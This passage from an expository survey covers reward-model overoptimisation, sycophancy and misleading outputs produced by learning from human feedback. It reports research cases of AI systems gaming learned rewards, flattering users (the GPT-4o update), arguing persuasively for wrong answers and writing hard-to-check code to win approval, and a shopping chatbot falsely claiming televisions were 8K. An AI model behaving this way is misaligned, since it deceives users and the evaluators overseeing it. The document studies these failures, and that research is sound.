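More training data can prevent this kind of failure. In a running task where the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, the network made the mistake when trained on 780 pairs but scored the better policy higher when trained on 52,326. Other remedies worked less well. Tien and colleagues penalised policies for leaving the range of recorded behaviour, but the policies exploited errors in the penalty too, and performance got worse. They also tried 50 rounds of fresh labels on the latest policy's behaviour, and performance stayed poor. They call this test preliminary, so it does not overturn the Atari results, but it suggests that fresh labels cannot always correct a reward model that has already gone wrong.

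*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) examines the same problem in reward models trained on labels collected in advance. It defines reward confusion as causal confusion that occurs during reward learning. Causal confusion is a model's reliance on features that merely accompany what matters. The paper also notes that a policy can pursue the wrong goal in a similar way. In the game CoinRun, the coin is always on the right during training, so a policy may learn to run right instead of to get the coin. If the reward was already correct, changing the reward model would not fix that error.

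### Labels for hypothetical behaviour

Developers may not think of cases like the molecular smiley before a policy exploits them. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) proposed a way to find such cases automatically. The method first learns a model of how the environment works, then constructs hypothetical behaviour. A user labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and the method retrains the reward model on those labels. This cycle repeats until the user is satisfied, and only then does a policy act on the learned reward.

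The method searches for four kinds of behaviour: those with the highest predicted reward, those with the lowest, those on which several reward models disagree most, and those least like anything already labelled. The search for high predicted reward is the most direct test for reward hacking, since it looks for the same errors that a policy would exploit. For each kind, the method looks for the behaviour τ that maximises

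J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

Here J measures the quality being searched for, p is the behaviour's probability under the environment model, and λ sets the weight given to realism.

Reddy and colleagues tested this on a simple map with a goal region and a trap. In training, the policy started in the lower left corner, far from the trap. The first demonstrations showed good positions up and to the right of the start, so the early reward model gave its highest scores to the upper right corner, beyond the goal. The search immediately proposed that corner, the simulated user labelled it neutral, and later proposals moved to the goal. When the policy then started near the trap, it never entered the trap. Policies from methods that labelled only real behaviour in the training environment failed 75 percent of the time, because their reward models had never learned about the trap.

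The researchers designed this test so that real behaviour in training would rarely reach the trap. When the policy started from the same place in training and testing, their method did no better than labelling real behaviour, and sometimes did worse. The method also needs a good model of the environment, which is hard to learn for complicated scenes. In a car-racing game, it worked best when the researchers restricted the search to realistic behaviour, partly because people may not understand strange sequences well enough to label them. This restriction is a drawback, because a reward model is most likely to be wrong about strange behaviour.

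The simulated users also always knew the true state of the environment. A human who sees a hypothetical robot hand in front of an object could approve a false grasp, as the original graders did. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that people may be unable to judge behaviour in complex, long-term tasks, such as managing a public transit system or choosing a sequence of drug treatments.

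## Text optimised against a learned judge: the gold reward experiments

Unlike a video game, text has no true score that a program can compute. To learn whether a chatbot's answers are still improving, researchers have to ask people, and they need many judgements because the differences are often small. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this expense by using a second reward model in place of people.

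This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. OpenAI had trained it on human comparisons for InstructGPT, a language model that follows instructions. A policy with 1.2 billion parameters wrote pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the researchers marked the answer with the higher gold score as better. They produced 100,000 comparisons this way and kept 10 percent for testing. They used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised the policy against a proxy and tracked the gold score, which did not influence the optimisation.

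They used two optimisation methods, reinforcement learning and best-of-n selection. In best-of-n selection, the policy generates n answers and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score, so the policy doesn't change.

With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Larger proxies and more labels raised the peak gold score, although proxies of every size learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation because its answers were better to begin with, but its gold score peaked after almost the same amount of optimisation.

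### How far a policy has moved

To say how much optimisation a policy had undergone, Gao and colleagues used KL divergence, named after Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler. It measures how different a policy's outputs have become from those of the policy it started as. For each answer y that the optimised policy gives, divide its new probability π(y) by its original probability π₀(y), take the natural logarithm, and average over the optimised policy's answers:

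KL = average of ln(π(y) / π₀(y))

The unit is the nat. An unchanged policy has moved 0 nats, while one that now always gives an answer it used to give one time in 100 has moved ln 100, or about 4.6 nats.

For best-of-n selection there is an exact formula, as long as no two answers tie:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The derivation ranks the original policy's answers by proxy score, from u = 0 for the worst to u = 1 for the best. Selection multiplies the probability density at rank u by n·u^(n−1), because the other n − 1 answers must all rank below the selected one. The KL divergence is the average of this factor's logarithm, ln n + (n − 1) ln u, over the selected answers. Since ln u averages −1/n over those answers, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. For n = 64, this is 4.16 − 0.98, or about 3.2 nats.

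Doubling n adds only about 0.7 nats, so the computation needed for further selection grows quickly. In a post on Goodhart's law, OpenAI reports that reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats on tasks such as summarisation before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-n selection would need about 60,000 answers per prompt to move that far.

Distance in nats is less useful for comparing different methods. Reinforcement learning moves the policy much farther than best-of-n selection does for the same gain. A policy could also learn to open every answer with an unusual greeting, which would move it a long way without affecting either score. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher maximum gold score.

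### Where the gold score peaks

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, and let R be the average gold score, counted from 0 at the start. Gao and colleagues found that these curves fitted their results:

Best-of-n selection: R = d(a − b d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b ln d)

Both a and b depend on the method and the proxy. Roughly, a sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and b sets how strongly the curve bends downwards.

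For best-of-n selection, the slope of the gold score curve is a − 2bd. The slope is zero at d = a/2b, where the score peaks at a²/4b. (A caption in the paper mistakenly gives a/2b, the distance at which the peak occurs, as the maximum score.) With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which corresponds to 6.25 nats, or the best of about 1,400 answers. It returns to its starting level when d is 5, or 25 nats.

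For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b − b ln d. This is zero when ln d = a/b − 1, so the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1), and its height is b times that distance. The gain returns to zero at d = e^(a/b), about 2.7 times as far as the peak, compared with twice as far for best-of-n selection.

These are fitted curves, and the reinforcement learning one must be wrong very near the start, where its slope is infinite. But Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from results with n up to 1,000, and it then successfully predicted the results up to 60,000.

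Random error in the proxy could not by itself explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance. Each extra point of proxy score then brings half a point of gold score on average, so the gold score keeps rising, only more slowly than the proxy score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in training, a proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. Tien and colleagues' feeding robot failed similarly when it moved the spoon past the mouth.

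Developers often subtract a penalty for KL divergence from the reward to keep a policy close to where it started. In these experiments the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. They expected fresh labels to help more. If developers cover the distance d in k equal rounds and train a new proxy before each one, the reinforcement learning formula predicts an extra gain of b·d·ln k, assuming that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, but it is consistent with the Atari experiments, in which new labels closed loopholes that frozen reward models left open.

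### A reward that works on ordinary answers

In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) constructs a very small example of the same rise and fall. A prompt has three possible answers. The policy gives A and B 49 percent of the time each, and C 2 percent of the time. The probability that an answer is acceptable, called its acceptability, is 0.9 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.4 for C. The learned reward is 60 percent acceptability and 40 percent an irrelevant feature. On that feature, A scores 0.2, B scores 0.3 and C scores 1.0. The reward for C is therefore 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.64. The rewards for A and B are 0.62 and 0.48, so the worst answer gets the highest reward.

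A developer who checked the reward on the policy's ordinary answers would find little wrong, because the reward's correlation with acceptability on those answers is 0.88. If the developer drew pairs of different answers, the reward would rank the better one higher 92 percent of the time, because nearly all the pairs would consist of A and B.

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of weight λ has a known best solution, which multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/λ), where r is the reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1. A smaller λ means stronger optimisation. Gans gives the acceptability at the start and in the limit, and the same formula gives the values between them.

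| Penalty weight λ | KL divergence (nats) | Share of answer C | Average learned reward | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.05 | 0.47 | 5% | 0.613 | 0.857 |
| 0.01 | 0.91 | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 2.30 | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| Approaching 0 | 3.91 | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

Light optimisation helps because it first moves probability from B to A, the better of the two common answers, whose learned reward is 0.14 higher. C's learned reward is only 0.02 higher than A's, and C starts out about 25 times rarer, so it takes over only under strong optimisation. The learned reward rises throughout, so it doesn't show when the policy has passed the best point.

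### More labels, larger models and ensembles

Gao and colleagues had found no tidy formula for how the amount of training data affects the peak. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a policy allowed to move K nats, they argue that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min(ln M, K))

While K is below ln M, moving the policy further can improve its answers, and the gain grows as √K, as it did early in the 2022 experiments. Once K exceeds ln M, the labels cannot support any more gain, and further optimisation risks exploiting the proxy's errors. A developer with ten times as many labels can therefore let the policy move about 2.3 nats further, but the extra gain is small, since going from 300,000 comparisons to 3 million raises √(ln M) by only about 9 percent.

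Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and selected the best of up to 8,192 answers. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation in peak gold score, compared with 80.3 percent for √M and 57.1 percent for a straight line in M. A curve based on plain ln M did almost as well, at 99.0 percent, so the evidence is much stronger for steeply diminishing returns than for the square root. The evidence for the square root was clearer with larger proxies trained on noiseless labels. The trend also held when the researchers randomly changed a third of the labels.

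The mathematical argument by Aouad and colleagues is less convincing than the fit. They treat the values of different answers as independent, so a comparison between two answers reveals nothing about a third. But developers train reward models to generalise to answers nobody has compared. Aouad and colleagues imitated reinforcement learning by reweighting a fixed pool of answers, and they leave tests with actual policy training and with human preferences for future work.

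Larger proxies helped in the 2022 experiments, where the values of b for best-of-n and reinforcement learning both fell smoothly as proxy size increased. Researchers have also tried ensembles, several reward models trained for the same task. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) compares ways of combining their scores. One method uses the lowest score that any member gives an answer, and another lowers the average score when members disagree. With either method, the gold score did not fall under best-of-n selection. Simple averaging did not prevent a fall when a quarter of the labels were wrong. Under reinforcement learning, preventing a fall also required a small KL penalty.

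Running several large reward models takes a lot of compute, but the models can share much of their network. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes one network with three output layers that reached gold scores similar to those of three complete models. The gold model had 6.7 billion parameters and the proxies had 1.3 billion. Under ordinary training, the gold score again rose and then fell.

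An ensemble helps only if its members make different mistakes. In Gans's example, a second model that gave answer C a reward of 0.50 would lower C's worst score enough for A to win. If both models had learned to reward the same irrelevant feature, C would still win. Members that learn from the same labels may well share such errors. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues, cited by Aouad and colleagues, concluded in 2023 that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

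### The gold model is also a learned criterion

In all these experiments, the gold score is the output of a network that learned from labels, so the experiments measure how far one learned criterion departs from another. Nobody checked whether the answers were correct or useful, which are the qualities people value in an answer.

Gao and colleagues' policy answered the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" many times, and a proxy with 12 million parameters selected the best answer from samples of different sizes. From 10 answers it chose "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. From 100 it chose an answer about a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34. From 30,000 it chose one that described a pothole as a "structural vulnerability" that lets water in and damages vehicles. That answer's gold score was 0.55, higher than the sponge's. Most people would surely prefer the sponge,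 so the optimisation ended well by the gold model's standard but not by theirs. Scores for single questions are erratic, and the published curves average over many questions, but averaging would not remove a consistent error in the gold model.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They studied the mismatch between a reward model and its labels, but not the separate mismatch between the labels and what people intend, which they illustrate with the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object. The gold model and the proxies also shared an architecture, so they may have shared some weaknesses. If so, the gold score could keep rising on answers that people would already reject, and actual quality would start to fall earlier than the curves suggest.

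The design does rule out careless or inconsistent graders as the cause of the fall, because the labels always agreed with the gold score. Even with tens of thousands of perfectly consistent labels available for training, the learned reward model still had errors that a policy could be optimised to exploit.

### What human raters found

Two years earlier, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) had run a similar experiment in which people judged the results. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, they trained policies to summarise Reddit posts. They valued a summary that faithfully conveys a post to someone who reads nothing else. Hired labellers compared about 65,000 pairs of summaries using written criteria such as accuracy and coverage, and the researchers trained a reward model on their choices.

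The researchers then trained a range of policies against an early version of the reward model, with weaker and weaker KL penalties, and asked labellers to compare the results with summaries written by people. Light optimisation improved the summaries. Further optimisation made them worse, even though the reward model predicted that people would prefer them, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. So the rise and fall also occurs when people judge the summaries, although this test gives less detail about the exact shape of the curve.

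Moderate optimisation still produced a large benefit. People preferred the summaries of the final policy, which had 1.3 billion parameters, to the human-written ones 61 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human-written summaries. OpenAI found something similar with WebGPT, a model that answers questions by browsing the web. Selecting the best of just four answers, a move of only 0.6 nats, significantly increased human preference for WebGPT's answers.

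Stiennon and colleagues also compared their reward models with ROUGE, which measures how much wording a summary shares with a reference summary. When they used each to pick the best of up to 2,048 summaries, quality peaked sooner with ROUGE, and at a much lower level. On summaries from the policy trained with human feedback, ROUGE agreed with labellers about 50 percent of the time, no better than chance. The reward model with 6.7 billion parameters agreed with them 62 percent of the time, down from about 70 percent on summaries from models without that training. But labellers also agreed with one another less often on those summaries, about 60 percent of the time, so part of the drop is probably because the summaries were closer in quality.

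The researchers also identified particular errors in the reward models by asking labellers to improve summaries with small edits. When an edit made a summary shorter, other people preferred the new version 76 percent of the time, but the larger reward model gave it the higher score only 63 percent of the time. Length also explained part of human judges' preference for the policies' summaries over the human-written ones, which fell by about 5 percentage points after the researchers corrected for it.

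Doubling the reward model's size raised its accuracy on held-out comparisons by about 1.8 percentage points, and doubling the labelled data raised it by about 1.1. The 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on all the data began to approach the accuracy of a single human at predicting labellers' choices.

That is a high standard only if the labellers' choices are good. In an earlier summarisation project, labellers rated the summaries highly while the researchers thought they were fairly poor. Stiennon and colleagues therefore gave their labellers detailed instructions and regular feedback, until the labellers agreed with the researchers 77 percent of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another.

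## Answers people approve of and answers that help them

If labellers rate poor summaries highly, a reward model that predicts their ratings perfectly will reward poor summaries, and more ratings from the same people will not fix this. The same problem arises with chatbots, because people want answers that are true and useful, but the criterion behind most labels is whether someone liked the answer when they read it.

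### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI trains the models behind ChatGPT on several reward signals, for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. In April 2025 it updated one of these models, GPT-4o, and added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that this was one of several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them when it shouldn't.

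The tests before release generally looked good. OpenAI tested the model on fixed sets of questions and then with a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI sided with the users and released the update. The user trial was poorly suited to detecting sycophancy because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings as the new reward signal.

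The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI later wrote that the model had validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* says the model endorsed harmful ideas. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a complaint on OpenAI's forum, says the model called people brilliant, visionary and sometimes divine. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

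In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. In its second, it called its diagnosis an early assessment. Neither reports an experiment that removed only the thumbs signal, so nobody outside the company can tell how much that signal contributed. It is clearer that approval in a trial was a poor guide to whether the model was fit to release.

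### How much do graders reward agreement?

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined whether sycophancy comes from the human preference labels used in training. They took 15,000 pairs of answers that crowd workers had compared for Anthropic, and had GPT-4 describe how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features. A simple statistical model based on those features correctly predicted the workers' choices on 71.3 percent of held-out pairs, about as often as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer workers preferred. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and workers also favored truthful answers.

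Sharma and colleagues also wrote 266 prompts in which a user states a misconception and asks for a comment. They compared truthful answers with sycophantic ones, which they made persuasive by using a reward model to select the best of 4,096. The reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the sycophantic answer higher than a bare correction 95 percent of the time. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45 percent of the time. Crowd workers without internet access also usually preferred the explained corrections, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These workers were not the users who held the misconceptions, so those who chose a sycophantic answer were presumably persuaded by it rather than protecting their pride.

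When the researchers put a request for truthful answers at the start of the conversation, the same reward model selected fewer sycophantic answers, so its ordinary scores did not reflect everything it could detect. As in Yudkowsky's reply to Hibbard, a network may be able to tell two things apart and still score the wrong one higher.

Agreement is often the right response, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated users' claims that deserved agreement from those that did not. They used a language model to grade answers in three sets of human comparisons: the Anthropic data (HH-RLHF), user votes from the public site Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, which has annotators in five countries. The table gives the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they preferred the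 less agreeable one.

| Users' claims | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 points | +8.6 points | +1.5 points |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, the two answers were most often equally agreeable. When they differed, much of the preference for the more agreeable answer was justified, which weakens the simple account that graders like flattery and models learn it from them. The large figure for invalid moral claims on Chatbot Arena is an exception, and the contrast with Community Alignment suggests that the results depend heavily on who gives the labels and what they think they are judging.

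Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest another way that training could produce sycophancy. If most claims in the data are valid, graders can correctly prefer agreement and still teach the network that agreement is good in general. The fault would then lie in what the network learned, as it did with Tien and colleagues' feeding robot. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend recruiting more representative graders and rebalancing the labels so that they don't favor agreement where users need correcting, but they did not train a model to test this.

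More recent models are still sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 of them and found that placing a matching profile of the user just before a question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. A conversation that revealed a different person's traits also raised it, while long neutral text slightly lowered it. These results measure the effect of what a model reads while in use. They don't show how much of its sycophancy came from a reward model.

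### Approval that rose without correctness

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test of whether training can make wrong answers more convincing, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually means training a policy on a reward learned from human judgements. In a reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In a programming task, they had ten minutes to judge a program and could run it on their own tests. The 35 readers were native English speakers, the 10 programmers were students with Python experience, and both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

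Wen and colleagues trained the reading model twice, once with a reward model made for the task and once with a general one trained on Chatbot Arena votes. Training barely changed how often any of the models answered correctly. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
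|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Readers used the full three minutes both times, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so carelessness doesn't explain the change. The reading model had become better at inventing evidence and arguing consistently for a wrong answer. The programming model wrote tangled code that evaluators found hard to follow, so they relied on their own few tests, which the code often passed. One such program passed only 26.8 percent of the full test suite, while the untrained model's more readable attempt passed 58.3 percent but failed the evaluator's first test.

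The reading results have a serious problem. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts) that the reward models were never given the passage, and that the policy was given so little of it that 86 to 88 percent of the questions were unanswerable. Neither could learn much about correctness, so training mainly rewarded persuasiveness. When Chandna and his coauthors supplied the full text and used a newer language model, training with the general reward model raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent. When they cut the text again, the newer model stayed close to guessing, so most of the gain came from restoring the missing text. They reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the study with human evaluators.

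Another version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They argue that they withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, since people in a hurry cannot check a long article against every answer. That is true of much grading, but their own evaluators did have the passage, so the reward model had less information than the people it stood in for. The reading experiment is therefore weak evidence about reward models trained with adequate information. It does show that people who had the passage approved about two thirds of the wrong answers, and a reward model that copied these people perfectly would have done the same.

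The programming experiment is better evidence that the human judgement was at fault. It rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, without using a learned reward model. Wen and colleagues chose this reward because evaluators mostly wrote a few simple tests themselves. Its correlation with evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, compared with 0.63 between different evaluators' verdicts and 0.49 for actual correctness. The reward therefore matched the human criterion about as closely as anyone could expect, and training on it raised approval without making the programs much more correct. The critics found that about 30 percent of the problem descriptions were also cut off before the end, though they would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of this result.

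### Length and the limits of correcting labels

Longer answers often win comparisons, sometimes because they contain more. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the reward that policies gain in training comes from length alone. They grouped answers by length into bands of 20 tokens (words or parts of words) and compared scores before and after training within each band. Among answers of similar length, only 2.0 percent of the gain remained on questions from WebGPT, compared with 27.2 percent on a set of general conversations and 53.4 percent on technical questions, where the answers were already near the maximum length.

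They then replaced the reward models with a reward based only on how close an answer came to a target length. On the WebGPT questions, language models acting as judges preferred the resulting answers to the original model's 56 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for a policy trained on the learned reward. On the conversations, the length reward did slightly better, at 64 percent against 63. The judges may themselves favour length, so the results are better evidence about the learned rewards than about the quality of the answers.

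Graders are only partly responsible for the reward models' reliance on length. The labels slightly favoured longer answers, but the models' scores depended on length much more. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the WebGPT labels by length, the correlation between score and length fell from 0.72 to −0.13, but accuracy at predicting the labels also fell, from 61.5 percent to 52.6 percent, barely better than chance. In the conversations, balancing hardly reduced the correlation. Another change to the reward models' training roughly halved the WebGPT correlation without reducing accuracy. Correcting for style can therefore help, but removing a bias from the labels does not guarantee that the network learns something better.

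*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) classes both verbosity and sycophancy as the exploitation of surface features. It attributes the problem to compression, in which training reduces everything people care about to a single score that retains the easily measured features. This explanation fits verbosity well but fits the faulty programs less well, because evaluators had approved those programs before anyone compressed their judgements into a score.

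### Ratings given after the purchase

If people misjudge an answer because they cannot foresee its consequences, developers could ask them to rate it later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tried this with chatbots that advise shoppers. Only the chatbot sees the table of three products' features. A customer who buys nothing gets a utility of 0, and one who buys a product that lacks a required feature gets −1. For a suitable product, the utility is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so a customer who pays $1,000 when the cheapest suitable television costs $800 gets 0.8.

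Suppose a customer needs an 8K television, and none of the three available is 8K. If the chatbot says so, the customer buys nothing and gets a utility of 0. If it falsely claims that the cheapest one is 8K, and the customer is 90 percent sure this is true, the customer expects a utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8 from buying it. The lie therefore gets a higher rating than the truth if the customer rates the chat when it ends, but a lower one if the customer waits until after delivery, when the actual utility is −1.

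The experimental results resembled this invented example. With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose throughout training while utility fell below zero, and one chatbot falsely told a customer that two televisions were 8K. With ratings given after the outcome, satisfaction and utility rose together. Waiting for real deliveries would be slow and sometimes harmful, so Liang and colleagues had a language model simulate the outcome. The simulation can contain mistakes, but the chatbot cannot improve its rating by raising false hopes, because its claims about the product do not affect what the simulation reveals.

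A language model simulated the customers during training, which limits what these results show about human graders. In a separate online study, though, real participants made better choices and were more satisfied when they used the chatbots trained on delayed ratings. Simulation was also easy here because a table recorded whether each product met the customer's needs, and no such table exists for advice about a career or an illness.

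### Would people still approve on reflection?

Someone could reply that all this discredits only hasty approval. On this view, what people care about is what they would approve of after careful thought, or something very close to it, and a quick thumbs-up is a poor measure of that.

The GPT-4o episode supports this reply fairly well, since the flattery that pleased people in a short trial drew complaints within days. The reading task supports it better. Wen and colleagues took the correct answers from panels of three to five people who had read the passages without a time limit, so their experiment measured how far hurried judgement falls short of unhurried judgement, which is the gap the reply predicts. Even so, developers have to train on the labels they can collect, and if those are hasty, the reward model still learns a symptom of what people want.

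The television is a harder case because a customer who cannot see the product table could think for a week without finding out that the screen is not 8K. So the reply has to be about what people would approve of after reflection *and* with all the relevant facts. That probably gives the right verdict on every purchase, but the verdict now depends mostly on the facts. The informed customer disapproves because the television lacks 8K, which it would lack whatever anyone thought of it. Informed approval is then a very reliable symptom, in von Wright's sense, of a good purchase, but the purchase is good for other reasons.

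Reflection may not lead to one settled answer either. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert points out that preferences drift during and after labelling and depend on how the choice is framed. Two careful readers might never agree about a poem, and there may be nothing beyond what they approve of on reflection that could make one of them right.

In medicine, even careful and unanimous approval can be wrong. Suppose a chatbot recommends two drugs that together cause harm after twenty years, through a mechanism nobody has discovered. Well-informed doctors with unlimited time would still approve the answer. Raters could catch the harm only if they knew things that no living person knows, and no developer can hire such raters. Simulating the consequences would not help, because the simulator would be based on the same doctors' knowledge.

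## Rewards that treat means as ends

Nobody could have foreseen the harm from those two drugs, but even accurate foresight can distort a learned reward. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. Her choice looks the same whether she enjoys vegetables or dislikes them and eats them for her health. If she enjoys them, an assistant should cook them more often, but if she eats them only for her health, it should look for a healthier ice cream.

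Vegetables help to make Alice healthy, whereas redness is only a symptom of ripeness. She is right to choose vegetables as a means to health, but a reward model is wrong if it learns that she wants them for their own sake.

### Reward and value

In reinforcement learning, the reward of a state is what the agent receives immediately for being in it. The state's value, in the technical sense, is the reward the agent can expect from then on if it acts as well as possible. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives the example of a chess player who cares only about winning. Capturing the opponent's queen brings no reward, but it leads to a position of high value because a win is now more likely.

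Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy's example has three states. In the common state, the reward is 0, and an agent that tries to leave succeeds with a small probability ε at each step. When it succeeds, it reaches the instrumental goal, where the reward is −1. It can stay or move on to the terminal goal, where the reward is a large number M. After one step at the terminal goal, it returns to the common state.

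Their diagrams use ε = 1/15 and M = 20. A policy that always moves on spends an average of 15 steps in the common state, one at the instrumental goal and one at the terminal goal. It earns 0 − 1 + 20 = 19 every 17 steps, or about 1.12 per step, the best possible result. A policy that stays at the instrumental goal earns −1 per step, the worst possible result.

Because the task never ends, future rewards would add up without limit. Marklund and colleagues therefore count only how far each reward is above or below the best policy's average reward of 1.12. If the common state has a value of 0, the terminal goal has a value of 20 − 1.12 = 18.88. The instrumental goal has a value of 18.88 − 1 − 1.12 = 16.76, because the policy receives a reward of −1 there and takes one more step to reach the terminal goal. The instrumental goal therefore has nearly the highest value, even though it has the lowest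 reward.

Suppose a learned score mixes value and reward, with weights β and 1 − β. The common state still scores 0, and a policy that stays at the instrumental goal collects that goal's score at every step.

| Weight on value (β) | Score at instrumental goal | Score at terminal goal | Average score if the policy keeps moving | True reward per step after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 20.00 | 1.12 | 1.12 |
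| 0.10 | 0.78 | 19.89 | 1.22 | 1.12 |
| 0.15 | 1.66 | 19.83 | 1.26 | −1.00 |
| 1 | 16.76 | 18.88 | 2.10 | −1.00 |

At β = 0.15, the terminal goal still scores about 12 times as high as the instrumental goal. But the policy can collect that score only once every 17 steps, while it gets a score of 1.66 at every step if it stays at the instrumental goal. Staying there therefore maximizes the learned score, even though it is the worst policy for the person.

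With these numbers, the change happens when β is about 0.13. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed β above 0 is enough if M is large enough and ε small enough. For example, when M is 1,000 and ε is 1/100, β only has to be about 0.011. A more valuable end makes the problem worse because it also raises the value of the means.

Rewarding progress can be harmless. The potential-based rewards that would have stopped the CoastRunners boat from collecting reward by circling give a policy credit only for moving to a more promising state. The learned score in this example instead gives credit for every step the policy spends in a promising state.

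### Why standard training can learn value

Marklund and colleagues also prove that standard training can learn the value function instead of the reward. They assume that a person comparing two clips scores each one by its total reward plus the value of the state where it ends. Marklund and Van Roy call this sum the bootstrapped return, and they put it into the Bradley-Terry formula. But the reward model is trained as if people considered only the rewards within the clips.

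The theorem covers comparisons between two single steps from the same starting state. It assumes unlimited data and comparisons that connect all the states, directly or through other states. The learned reward then equals the value function plus a constant.

In the proof, both clips start in the same state, so the reward there cancels out, and only the difference in value between the two end states affects the choice. To predict the choices correctly, the reward model must give those end states rewards that differ by the same amount. Since the comparisons connect all the states, the same is true of any two states.

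The result depends mainly on the assumption that people consider where a clip is leading, while the training method assumes they don't. If people judged only the rewards within clips, standard training could recover those rewards. Unlimited data only removes chance errors, and single-step clips make value replace reward completely. With longer clips, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value, but the table shows that even a mixture can be harmful.

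The theorem holds even if nobody is wrong about anything. In the three-state example, the last row of the table shows the result for a person with perfect foresight. With ε = 1/15, the policy gets stuck in this way whenever M is above about 1.08.

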